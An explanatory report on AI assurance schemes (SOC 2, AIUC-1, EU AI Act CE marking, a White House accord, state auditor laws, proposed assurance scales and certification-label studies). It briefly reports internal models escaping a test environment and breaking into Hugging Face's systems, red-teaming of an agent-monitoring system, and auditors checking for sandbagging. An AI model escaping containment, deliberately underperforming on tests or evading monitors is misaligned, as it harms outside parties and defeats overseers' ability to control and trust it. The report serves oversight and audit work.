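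A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The company describes its own system, and the accountant gives an opinion on that description and on the controls.

The Journal of Accountancy podcast episode *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* says that a SOC 2 report isn't a certification. An accountant can give a favourable overall opinion and still list controls that failed on some occasions, so buyers have to read the report. A seller that advertises itself as "SOC 2 certified" gives them the impression that reading it is unnecessary.

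The criteria also predate most AI agents. According to Umesh, the AICPA published a draft in October 2026 that adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and prompt manipulation (feeding an AI system text that makes it misbehave). The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027. Until then, an AI company can get a clean SOC 2 report without anyone trying to manipulate its agent. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026), the AICPA also proposed changes in November to the criteria for describing the system under examination. That description determines what the rest of the report covers.

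A more immediate concern is that too little work may go into some SOC reports. Software vendors now sell tools that collect a company's evidence for the accountant, and some promise a quick, cheap report. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, accountants warn that high-volume work may reduce the reports' quality and objectivity.

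Suppose Marlow buys such a tool, and the vendor recommends an accountant who gets most of their clients from that vendor. The vendor has promised Marlow a report within two weeks. If the accountant asks for more evidence, the report will be late, and the vendor may send the next client to someone less demanding. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers* tells accountants to watch for this kind of dependence. It warns against contracts that give the vendor control over professional judgement or access to evidence, and against any arrangement that limits the accountant's freedom to set the scope and timing of the work or to report deficiencies.

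Some of the accountants who complain presumably lose business to the cheaper services, which is a reason to discount their complaints a little, but the AICPA took the problem seriously enough to act. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan under which AICPA staff, from 1 June 2026, would identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which engagements to inspect. The plan should improve the average report over time, but a reader still can't tell from a report's cover whether the accountant spent two weeks or four months on it.

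### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

A SOC 2 examination mostly covers the company behind an AI agent. The AIUC-1 standard also includes tests of the agent itself. It is owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. Schellman, which audits companies for AIUC-1, argues that agents need a separate standard because they act on their mistakes. An agent that opens the wrong file may set off further processes in other systems, and retraining the model afterwards won't undo them.

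The standard has six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Under an arrangement Schellman announced in February 2026, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence, writes a detailed report and gives "certification guidance". The tests consist of thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and AIUC repeats them every quarter.

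Quarterly retesting is an advantage over the yearly audits of ISO/IEC 42001 because agents change quickly, but a company that updates its agent weekly still ships about a dozen versions between tests. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, so two agents certified in March and September may have met different requirements. A buyer should ask for the date of the last test and the edition of the standard.

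AIUC has more roles than certifiers usually do. With ISO/IEC 42001, one organisation writes the standard, another audits against it, and a third accredits the auditor. AIUC owns the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. The insurance could make AIUC stricter, since an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But AIUC also grows by certifying more agents, and outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger.

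Schellman calls itself the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1 in the headline of its announcement, but the first "authorized" auditor in the text, where it also describes a partnership with AIUC. Approval by a scheme's owner is a weaker credential than accreditation by a separate body such as ANAB, though it is reasonable for an owner to choose its auditors. Schellman holds both kinds of credential, for different standards, so readers can easily confuse them.

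On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they present it as the first comprehensive and independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because an accountant can check whether Marlow limits who may change the filter's settings, and AIUC can check whether a hostile email gets past the filter.

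"Comprehensive" is harder to justify, because business risk is mainly risk to the companies that sell and use AI, and a review of it needn't cover harm to anyone else. The pairing is also likely to lead people to call SOC 2 a certification, though the AICPA has tried to explain that it isn't one.

### What certificate holders announce

Companies usually announce an AIUC-1 certificate in a press release. The releases are mostly accurate about which product the certificate covers, but their headlines and quotations tend to imply broader coverage.

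In an August press release, KPMG (2026) said it was the first of the four largest accounting firms "to achieve AIUC-1 certification". In the next paragraph, KPMG explains that the certificate covers one platform it developed, aIQ Capture. The certificate is not evidence about KPMG's many other AI tools. In the same release, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that KPMG has a 150-year legacy built on trust and that this trust "now extends to AI".

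KPMG also reports that the platform "underwent more than 900 technical tests", including attempts to make it hallucinate or follow malicious instructions. This is more detail than most companies offer, but the release doesn't include the number of failures. As with AILuminate, a system can presumably fail some tests and still meet the standard. A buyer would learn more from the failures than from the total.

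Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, goes further in its release, claiming that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in the high-stakes settings where accountants work. AIUC's tests can show that the agents withstood a set of attacks, but their safety at a particular firm also depends on which files the firm lets them open and who checks their work. The release also quotes Dattani as saying that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". No certificate can establish that an agent is safe for every buyer, because the certifier doesn't know where each buyer will deploy it.

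The Fieldguide release also shows how closely the parties work together. Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so the company holds the certificate and also sells software to the people who audit for it. The release says Schellman conducted the certification, but Schellman's announcement in February said AIUC was responsible for the testing and the certificate. In the release, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, praises Fieldguide for going through "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". None of this is evidence that the audit was lax, but an auditor who appears in a client's publicity is helping to sell the product, so the praise deserves less weight than the audit.

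Many of these announcements are about being the first in a category to be certified. Fieldguide was the first AI platform in audit and advisory work, and KPMG was the first of the Big Four. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports BlackLine's claim to be the first "agentic financial operations platform". Almost any certificate holder can be first if the category is narrow enough, and the order in which companies were certified has no bearing on how safe their agents are.

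### Two routes to a CE mark

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to show that their products comply with the law before selling them in the EU. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or biometric identification, or if it serves as a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift.

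The rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly. For now, a CE mark on an AI product generally refers to some other law, such as the rules on medical devices.

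Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. This route is called internal control. The company checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements. It compares its technical documentation with the rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and confirms that it developed the software, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

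The result is a self-attestation, but it is much better backed than a page on the company's website, because authorities can demand the documentation and fine a maker that breaks the rules for high-risk systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the maker's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

Makers of biometric systems can choose internal control, which means assessing the system themselves, if they have fully applied the official European standards for the Act's requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The notified body examines the maker's quality management and technical documentation and issues a certificate. For AI in a regulated product, the maker follows the procedure for that product, which for many medical devices already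 includes a notified body.

Buyers can distinguish the notified-body route from internal control by checking the CE mark, which has an identification number next to it only if a notified body took part. The notified body's certificate can last up to four years for listed uses and five for regulated products. On either route, the maker has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification to the system.

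The Act relies heavily on makers and limits outside assessment, at least for an initial phase. Its drafters reasoned that existing certifiers had experience with the safety of physical products, while AI in areas such as hiring carries different kinds of risk. That is a fair argument for waiting until competent assessors exist, but the limit means that the same mark will cover a hiring tool that only its maker has checked and a medical device that outsiders have examined.

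The CE mark also doesn't show which law it refers to. Marlow's filter isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but it will probably carry a CE mark anyway, because another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require one on most software products from December 2027. A shop would be wrong to take that mark as a sign that Marlow had complied with the AI Act. To find out which laws the product complies with, the shop would have to open the declaration of conformity, which lists them.

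Providers of large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have separate duties under the EU AI Act, and the models themselves don't get a CE mark. A company that builds one into a hiring tool has to assess the tool. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help with the paperwork, but it doesn't replace the provider's duties or the assessment of the tool.

### The White House accord of September 2026

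None of these schemes was designed to check whether the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe. With its Accord on Super Intelligence, the White House tried to get developers to bring in outsiders to check for such risks. (President Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to use it.) Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

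webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out four layers of controls that each company agreed to:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
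3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

The accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

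In the third layer, an outside assessor can confirm that a company's controls do what the company meant them to do without checking whether they are strong enough. Marlow's filter, for example, meets the company's own overall target, so it is operating as intended even though it misses nearly a third of the leaks in attachments. Yet the signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", which is a claim about the models as well as the controls. Under the four layers, the assessors' reports go to the board, and the company doesn't have to publish them.

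Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord requires independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. The problem would be worse if the same firm had helped design the controls.

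Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as disclosed at the top of the article. Stricter rules about who may assess AI developers would probably bring Schellman business. But her reading of the accord is correct, and anyone can check it against the text. The word "independent" there could cover both METR's September work on Claude Mythos 5.1, where METR took no payment but Anthropic could edit its draft, and work by a firm that depends on the developer for half its income.

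Desai's proposed remedies are minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Disclosure and published methods would help readers no matter who did the assessment. Minimum qualifications are trickier, because rules modelled on accounting could favour large audit firms over small groups that know far more about testing dangerous models. Desai partly allows for this by saying that assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

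Schellman offers AIUC-1 customers "certification guidance," which could mean explaining the process or advising them on how to pass. Advising them would bring Schellman close to the conflict that Desai warns about, so a definition of independence would have to distinguish the two.

### State rules for auditors

Three American states have begun to address questions that the accord leaves open. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures that lawmakers passed in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and helped with some of these, so its optimism is unsurprising, but the measures are specific.

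- Illinois, through SB 315, requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.
- California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verifiers. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting AI audits.
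- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license verifiers. The coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The Illinois law is the only one of these that requires a developer to undergo an audit. California and Virginia are working on rules for who may call themselves an auditor, which should make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly firm with no relevant skills.

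But a licence can't make up for weak tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is still "notoriously difficult", and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A registered auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety framework without knowing whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model.

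## What do the proposed scales of AI assurance mean, level by level?

An "independent assessment" of an AI company can mean a week reviewing its documents or several years inside its offices. In 2026, three groups of researchers proposed scales that would be more informative than that phrase. Two of the scales run from 1 to 4, but they measure different things.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Each level grades how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the product is. Miles Brundage, who once led policy at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper's dozens of co-authors include staff of METR and AIUC, so some of them do the kind of work they recommend.

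The levels differ partly in how much of a model auditors can see. With black-box access, they can send it prompts and read its answers. White-box access also lets them study its inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two.

| Level | Duration | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart and some internal information about the audited system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
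| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with samples of training and testing logs | Safety cases, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, with training data and detailed logs | Any system, process or decision the auditors want to examine | Several million dollars a year |
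| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, and the models and training data themselves | Full access for several separately chosen teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and the authors attach "very high uncertainty" to them.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and make some attempts to break the system's safeguards. They also read the company's documents and interview a few key people. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An audit at this level is enough to find abilities that show up under standard tests, basic safeguard failures, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not abilities that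 take skill to draw out or systems the company never mentioned. The auditors will also probably believe staff who describe a procedure that nobody follows.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, study the model with its safeguards removed, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They might conclude that they reproduced the company's results and that the company followed its release procedure. This kind of audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked test results, but it would miss a well-organised fraud or problems in systems the auditors didn't sample.

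At AAL-3 the auditors stay for years and review major decisions as the company makes them. They track its computing power so that they would notice a large undisclosed training run, and could report that there had been none above an agreed size. Someone other than the company must pay them. They should catch most concealment, but a company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

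AAL-4 is meant for that sceptical party, and the idea comes from arms control. If the United States and China agreed on safety standards for AI, each would want proof that the other was complying. Several teams with no shared dependencies would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They could then confirm that a company was keeping to limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even if it was trying hard to cheat. The remaining risks are an evasion technique that nobody has thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

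In January 2026 the authors thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

### A high level with a bad result

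An auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues note this but mostly give favourable examples, because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditors publish. That expectation is realistic, but the favourable examples make it easier to misread "AAL-3" as a sign that a company's safeguards are good.

The level matters most when the auditors find nothing. Suppose 40 out of 100 companies have a certain serious fault, which an AAL-1 audit finds half the time and an AAL-3 audit finds nine times in ten (these numbers are invented). If all 100 companies have an AAL-1 audit, 80 get a clean report, and 20 of those, or one in four, have the fault. If they have an AAL-3 audit instead, 64 get a clean report, and four of those, or one in sixteen, have the fault.

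The assurance level matters much less for judging whether to believe an audit that finds a fault. If auditors break through a company's safeguards in the second week of an AAL-1 audit, the flaw is as real as one found in the second year of an AAL-3 audit.

Higher levels combine greater confidence with broader scope and more independence. An AAL-1 audit mainly covers one system, while an AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. The levels were designed this way so that the higher ones would rule out abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions about a whole company drawn from correct findings about one part. But real audits don't always combine these features in the same way. An audit in which a team has white-box access to a single model for two years, but sees nothing else of the company, has no obvious place on the scale.

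At AAL-1, the lowest level of the scale, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this work wouldn't qualify as an audit in some fields, but they include it because it still provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment.

They also admit that, when most of the paper was finished, they learned someone had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning. In computer security, AAL already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, a grade for how securely people log in, and AAL3 is the top grade. A security engineer who sees "AAL-3" in an AI company's brochure could easily think it refers to login security.

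### Which levels auditors have reached

AAL-1 is roughly what outside testers were already doing when the scale appeared (Fortune, 2026). It was still the usual practice later that year, when Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) found in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators tested models through an API, the programming interface that lets other software send requests to a model.

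Some assessments fall short of AAL-1, in which an auditor tests a model. Jurkovic and colleagues described their document-only review of Anthropic's August risk report as "relatively lightweight".

Charnock and colleagues describe two deeper assessments, in which the evaluators worked with the developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In both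 cases the evaluators saw things that an AAL-1 auditor normally wouldn't, but the scope was narrow and they had no more time than an AAL-1 audit would allow.

METR's autumn study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research comes closest to AAL-2. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR took no payment and held some fifteen interviews. Its access and time, including the internal data it saw, roughly match what AAL-2 calls for. But METR was answering one question, and an AAL-2 auditor would also have to examine the company's broader safety practices.

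An AAL-3 audit takes several years, so nobody can have completed one in the months since Brundage and colleagues published the scale. Anthropic may have started something that could become one. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and its chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement. But an AAL-3 auditor would have the authority to examine anything. Charnock and colleagues, who want access like the METR team's to become standard, would still let a developer refuse a request if it gave a specific reason.

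AVERI also plans to run some audit pilots. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the aim as getting "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

### A rating set by the weakest stage

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give an AI system one of four ratings:

1. The assessors didn't have enough access to judge.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
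3. The system meets baseline expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

A rating of 1 therefore describes the assessment, while the other three ratings describe the system. The researchers intended the framework for outside assessors, but they define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A colleague from another department would count as a third party under this definition, but would not be independent under the ISO/IEC one.

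The assessors divide the system's life into five stages, from deciding what it is for to monitoring it in use. Each stage has subcategories, such as data collection or user guidance. The assessors give each subcategory one score for the process and another for the outcome, so a full assessment of all 41 subcategories has 82 scores. Each score is Lagging (1), Basic (2), Intermediate (3) or Industry-Leading (4).

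A stage's rating depends on its worst score. If the assessors couldn't score something for lack of access, the stage gets a 1. Otherwise, a worst score of Lagging gives the stage a 2, Basic gives it a 3, and Intermediate or better gives it a 4. The whole system gets the rating of its lowest-rated stage.

Suppose the assessors score Marlow's filter Intermediate on 81 of the 82 points. It scores Lagging on the other because Marlow has no way to return customers to the previous version if a new one fails. The deployment stage gets a 2, so the filter gets a 2 overall, even though four other stages get a 4. If Marlow writes a rollback procedure but doesn't test it, that point rises to Basic and the filter gets a 3. Once Marlow has tested the procedure, assigned people to run it and set up automatic alerts, the filter gets a 4. Across these changes, the average of the 82 scores rises only from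 2.98 to 3.00.

A good argument for the rule is that a customer with a broken filter gains nothing from Marlow's excellent data collection. The rule also gives companies a reason to cooperate, since refusing access earns the lowest rating. But it can hide a finding. If Marlow withholds its training data, the overall rating drops to 1, and a reader who doesn't check the rating for each stage in the full report won't learn that the assessors also found a Lagging score.

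There is little evidence so far on how well this works. The researchers tried the framework on a tool for tagging business documents, which its owner had already shut down, and a system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed eleven people but collected no data, performance results or documentation to score the outcomes. On a strict reading of their rules, neither system could have scored above 1.

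They also asked six experts, most of whom thought the framework was sound. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Another thought the framework was less suited to general-purpose AI, the kind of AI Brundage and colleagues wrote their scale for.

### Tiers for evidence of benefit

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, want certificates to show whether an AI system benefits people. They reviewed ten schemes and guidelines, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act, and found that none requires evidence of such benefit. A hiring tool could satisfy all the rules on risk management and still choose people no better than the method it replaced.

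One proposed scale is a certificate with several tiers. A company could earn the lowest tier with evidence that many careful developers already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of what happened to people after the system came into use. The tiers are modelled on medicine, where expert opinion ranks below observational studies, which rank below randomised trials and systematic reviews.

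The other model is LEED, a rating system for green buildings. NTIA, a US government agency, lists LEED's four grades as certified, silver, gold and platinum. A building collects points across energy, water, materials and other categories, so it can earn a grade without doing well on every criterion. Similarly, an AI system with excellent safety test results but no long-term evidence of benefit could get an entry-level certificate.

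This is close to the opposite of the weakest-stage rule. Partial credit encourages companies to start and to collect better evidence later. It works less well for safety, where strength in one area may not make up for a failure in another. For example, a building with poor water use is still usable, but an agent that leaks medical records shouldn't earn credit for being easy to understand.

The proposal also doesn't yet set the number of tiers or the threshold for any of them, so nobody can work out which tier a product belongs in.

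### What a "3" means on each scale

| Scale | What it grades | Meaning of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Confidence in the auditors' conclusion | The auditors had years of deep access. What they found may be good or bad |
| Overall and stage ratings (Kim and colleagues) | Access first, then compliance | The assessors saw enough, and the weakest part is only at the baseline |
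| Subcategory scores (Kim and colleagues) | One process or outcome | Intermediate, which is good enough for a stage rating of 4 |
| Certificate tiers (Papakonstantinou and colleagues) | Strength of the evidence, especially of benefit | Not yet defined |

If Marlow advertised its filter as having "level 3 assurance", a reader who knew the AALs would think auditors had spent years inside the company. On Kim and colleagues' scale, it might mean a few rounds of interviews and a product that meets minimum expectations. A single report in their format can also use 3 to mean Intermediate in one place and baseline in another.

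The lowest levels are just as confusing, because an AAL-1 audit supports a modest conclusion, while a 1 on Kim and colleagues' scale means that the assessors couldn't reach a conclusion.

### One number or several

A single number is easy to write into a contract, and it helps people who have to choose between products but can't judge the evidence themselves. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. These investors would pay attention to a trustworthy grade, but most couldn't work one out from a long technical report.

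A contract that required only "AAL-2 or higher" could be met by an audit that found the company's safeguards useless, so the buyer has to specify the conclusion as well as the level. The same is true of the grades in the Common Criteria, an older scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, because they too describe how thorough the evaluation was. If the contract instead required a 3 on Kim and colleagues' scale, the buyer would know that the product met the baseline, but not whether the assessors had spent three weeks or a year evaluating it.

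It makes more sense to rate the depth of the checking and the state of the system separately than to merge the two scales. Anyone merging them would have to decide whether a thorough audit with a worrying result should score higher or lower than a quick audit with a reassuring one, and the answer depends on what the reader wants to know.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values independent auditing but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an auditor could have all the access and time that AAL-3 requires and still be unsure whether a system poses that risk.

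METR's autumn study supports her. Although METR had far more access than outside evaluators usually get, it reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Bot Mutiny reports one unredacted example, in which METR's benchmark estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

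On a scale that sets the level by access, time and methods, this study would rank well above a three-week AAL-1 test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack. The three-week test's auditors might still be more certain of their answer if they saw the model write one.

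## How do the public and specialists read AI certification labels?

Most people who see a certificate or an assurance level never read the report behind it. They decide whether to use the product after seeing a seal on a web page or a phrase such as "independently certified". Several research groups have studied how people react to such labels on AI products, usually by asking how much they trust a product with and without one.

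Extra trust helps readers only if they trust good systems more than bad ones. Suppose Marlow's filter stops 96% of leaks and a competitor's stops 60%, and shops that know nothing about either give both a trust rating of 4 out of 7. If both products carry a seal and both ratings rise to 5, the shops are no better at choosing between them. If only Marlow's filter carries the seal and only its rating rises, the seal helps shops choose the better filter. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing a seal on one imaginary product, and most of the experiments on AI labels use imaginary products.

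The researchers can reasonably argue that a label that raises trust is working as intended if certifiers give it only to good systems, and that whether certifiers do so is a separate question. But readers should also respond to how strong a certificate is and what it covers, and an experiment can test whether they do.

### Trust in imaginary products

The best-known early study is *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Scharowski, Benk and colleagues. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss population, about low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. A label raised both trust in the AI and willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. Interviewees said a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about the AI's performance were harder to settle. This is a drawback for a safety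 label, because safety can depend on performance, as it does for a filter.

The survey asked for trust ratings before and after people saw the label, so respondents may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, reduce this problem by comparing separate groups. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. In the third experiment, some instead considered an AI that recommends music. A simple label marked the system as trustworthy AI, and a fuller one also listed seven principles from the European Commission's expert group. Participants rated the system from 1 to 7 on its competence, on its goodwill and integrity, and on whether they would use it.

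| Experiment | Participants | Label | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | Same experiment | With seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, quotas matched to the UK population | With seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

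The third experiment deserves the most weight because its sample is the largest and closest to the general public. Its effects were much smaller than those in the second, even though its comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", which should have widened the gap. The label raised average intention to use from 3.40 to 4.04 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, which is a move from mild reluctance to indifference.

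Unlike the Swiss survey, the third experiment found no clear sign that the label matters more when the stakes are high. The label's estimated effect on intention to use was 0.17 points higher in the high-stakes group, with a margin of error from 0.22 lower to 0.56 higher, so a moderate difference is still possible. One explanation from de Almeida and colleagues is that people use the label as a shortcut and assume that the certifier has already allowed for the risks of that particular use. That assumption would be wrong for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example.

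The goodwill ratings suggest that participants over-read the label in a similar way. Participants rated statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", which there is little reason to believe about software that screens job applications. In the third experiment, the label raised these ratings at least as much as it raised the competence ratings.

The label also lowered ratings of products that lacked it. In the third experiment, each participant rated two systems. Those who saw a label on one system gave the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from participants who saw no labels. They also reported a lower intention to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32). These lower ratings are justified if the unlabelled system failed an assessment, but they make people's trust less accurate if its maker is a small company still waiting for an auditor.

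The paper concludes that labels are "an effective non-technical method for communicating trustworthiness". The experiments don't support this, because MyJob doesn't exist and had no trustworthiness to communicate. They do show that a label with a short explanation persuades people. Participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Buyers rarely get that much explanation next to a real seal, so the effect in a shop could well be weaker.

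### Who stands behind the seal

Not every experiment has found that seals raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally made no difference, although trust in the AI system rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

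*How to Certify AI* (2024), by Kahdan, Stead and Salge, also found that the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness most. The criteria and frequency of certification had a moderate effect, while self-certification and a code of conduct had almost none. The 203 participants, all in Germany, took part in conjoint experiments, in which people judge options that differ in several ways at once and researchers work out how much weight each feature carries.

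Kahdan and colleagues also varied what the certificate covered. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the development process or the company's management system. This preference was sound, because a management-system certificate is weak evidence about any one product. For low-risk uses, however, people trusted management-system certificates most. Perhaps they see less need for a product test when little can go wrong, but the result could also mean that they don't clearly understand the difference between the certificates.

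A reader who gives every maker's statement the same low weight would rate Marlow's well-tested self-attestation no higher than a competitor's unsupported promise, though some doubt about self-certification is sensible.

Practitioners seem more open to self-certification if they can check it. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom had built or trained AI models themselves. Opinions were mixed. One software developer wanted something centralised so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Another liked having access to the certification tools because he could check for himself whether a label was right. Many wanted an official, independent authority but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried about subjectivity. Concerns included an authority taking bribes and companies tricking the system,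 which one interviewee said had happened with organic food labels.

The sample was small, 14 of the 16 were men, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. Still, the interviews suggest that these practitioners were less dismissive than the German participants partly because developers can sometimes rerun the measurements themselves, while consumers usually have to take the maker's word for them.

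### Labels that can carry bad news

A seal is either present or absent, and its absence is hard to interpret because the product may have failed or the maker may never have applied. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, instead tested a traffic-light label, with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high.

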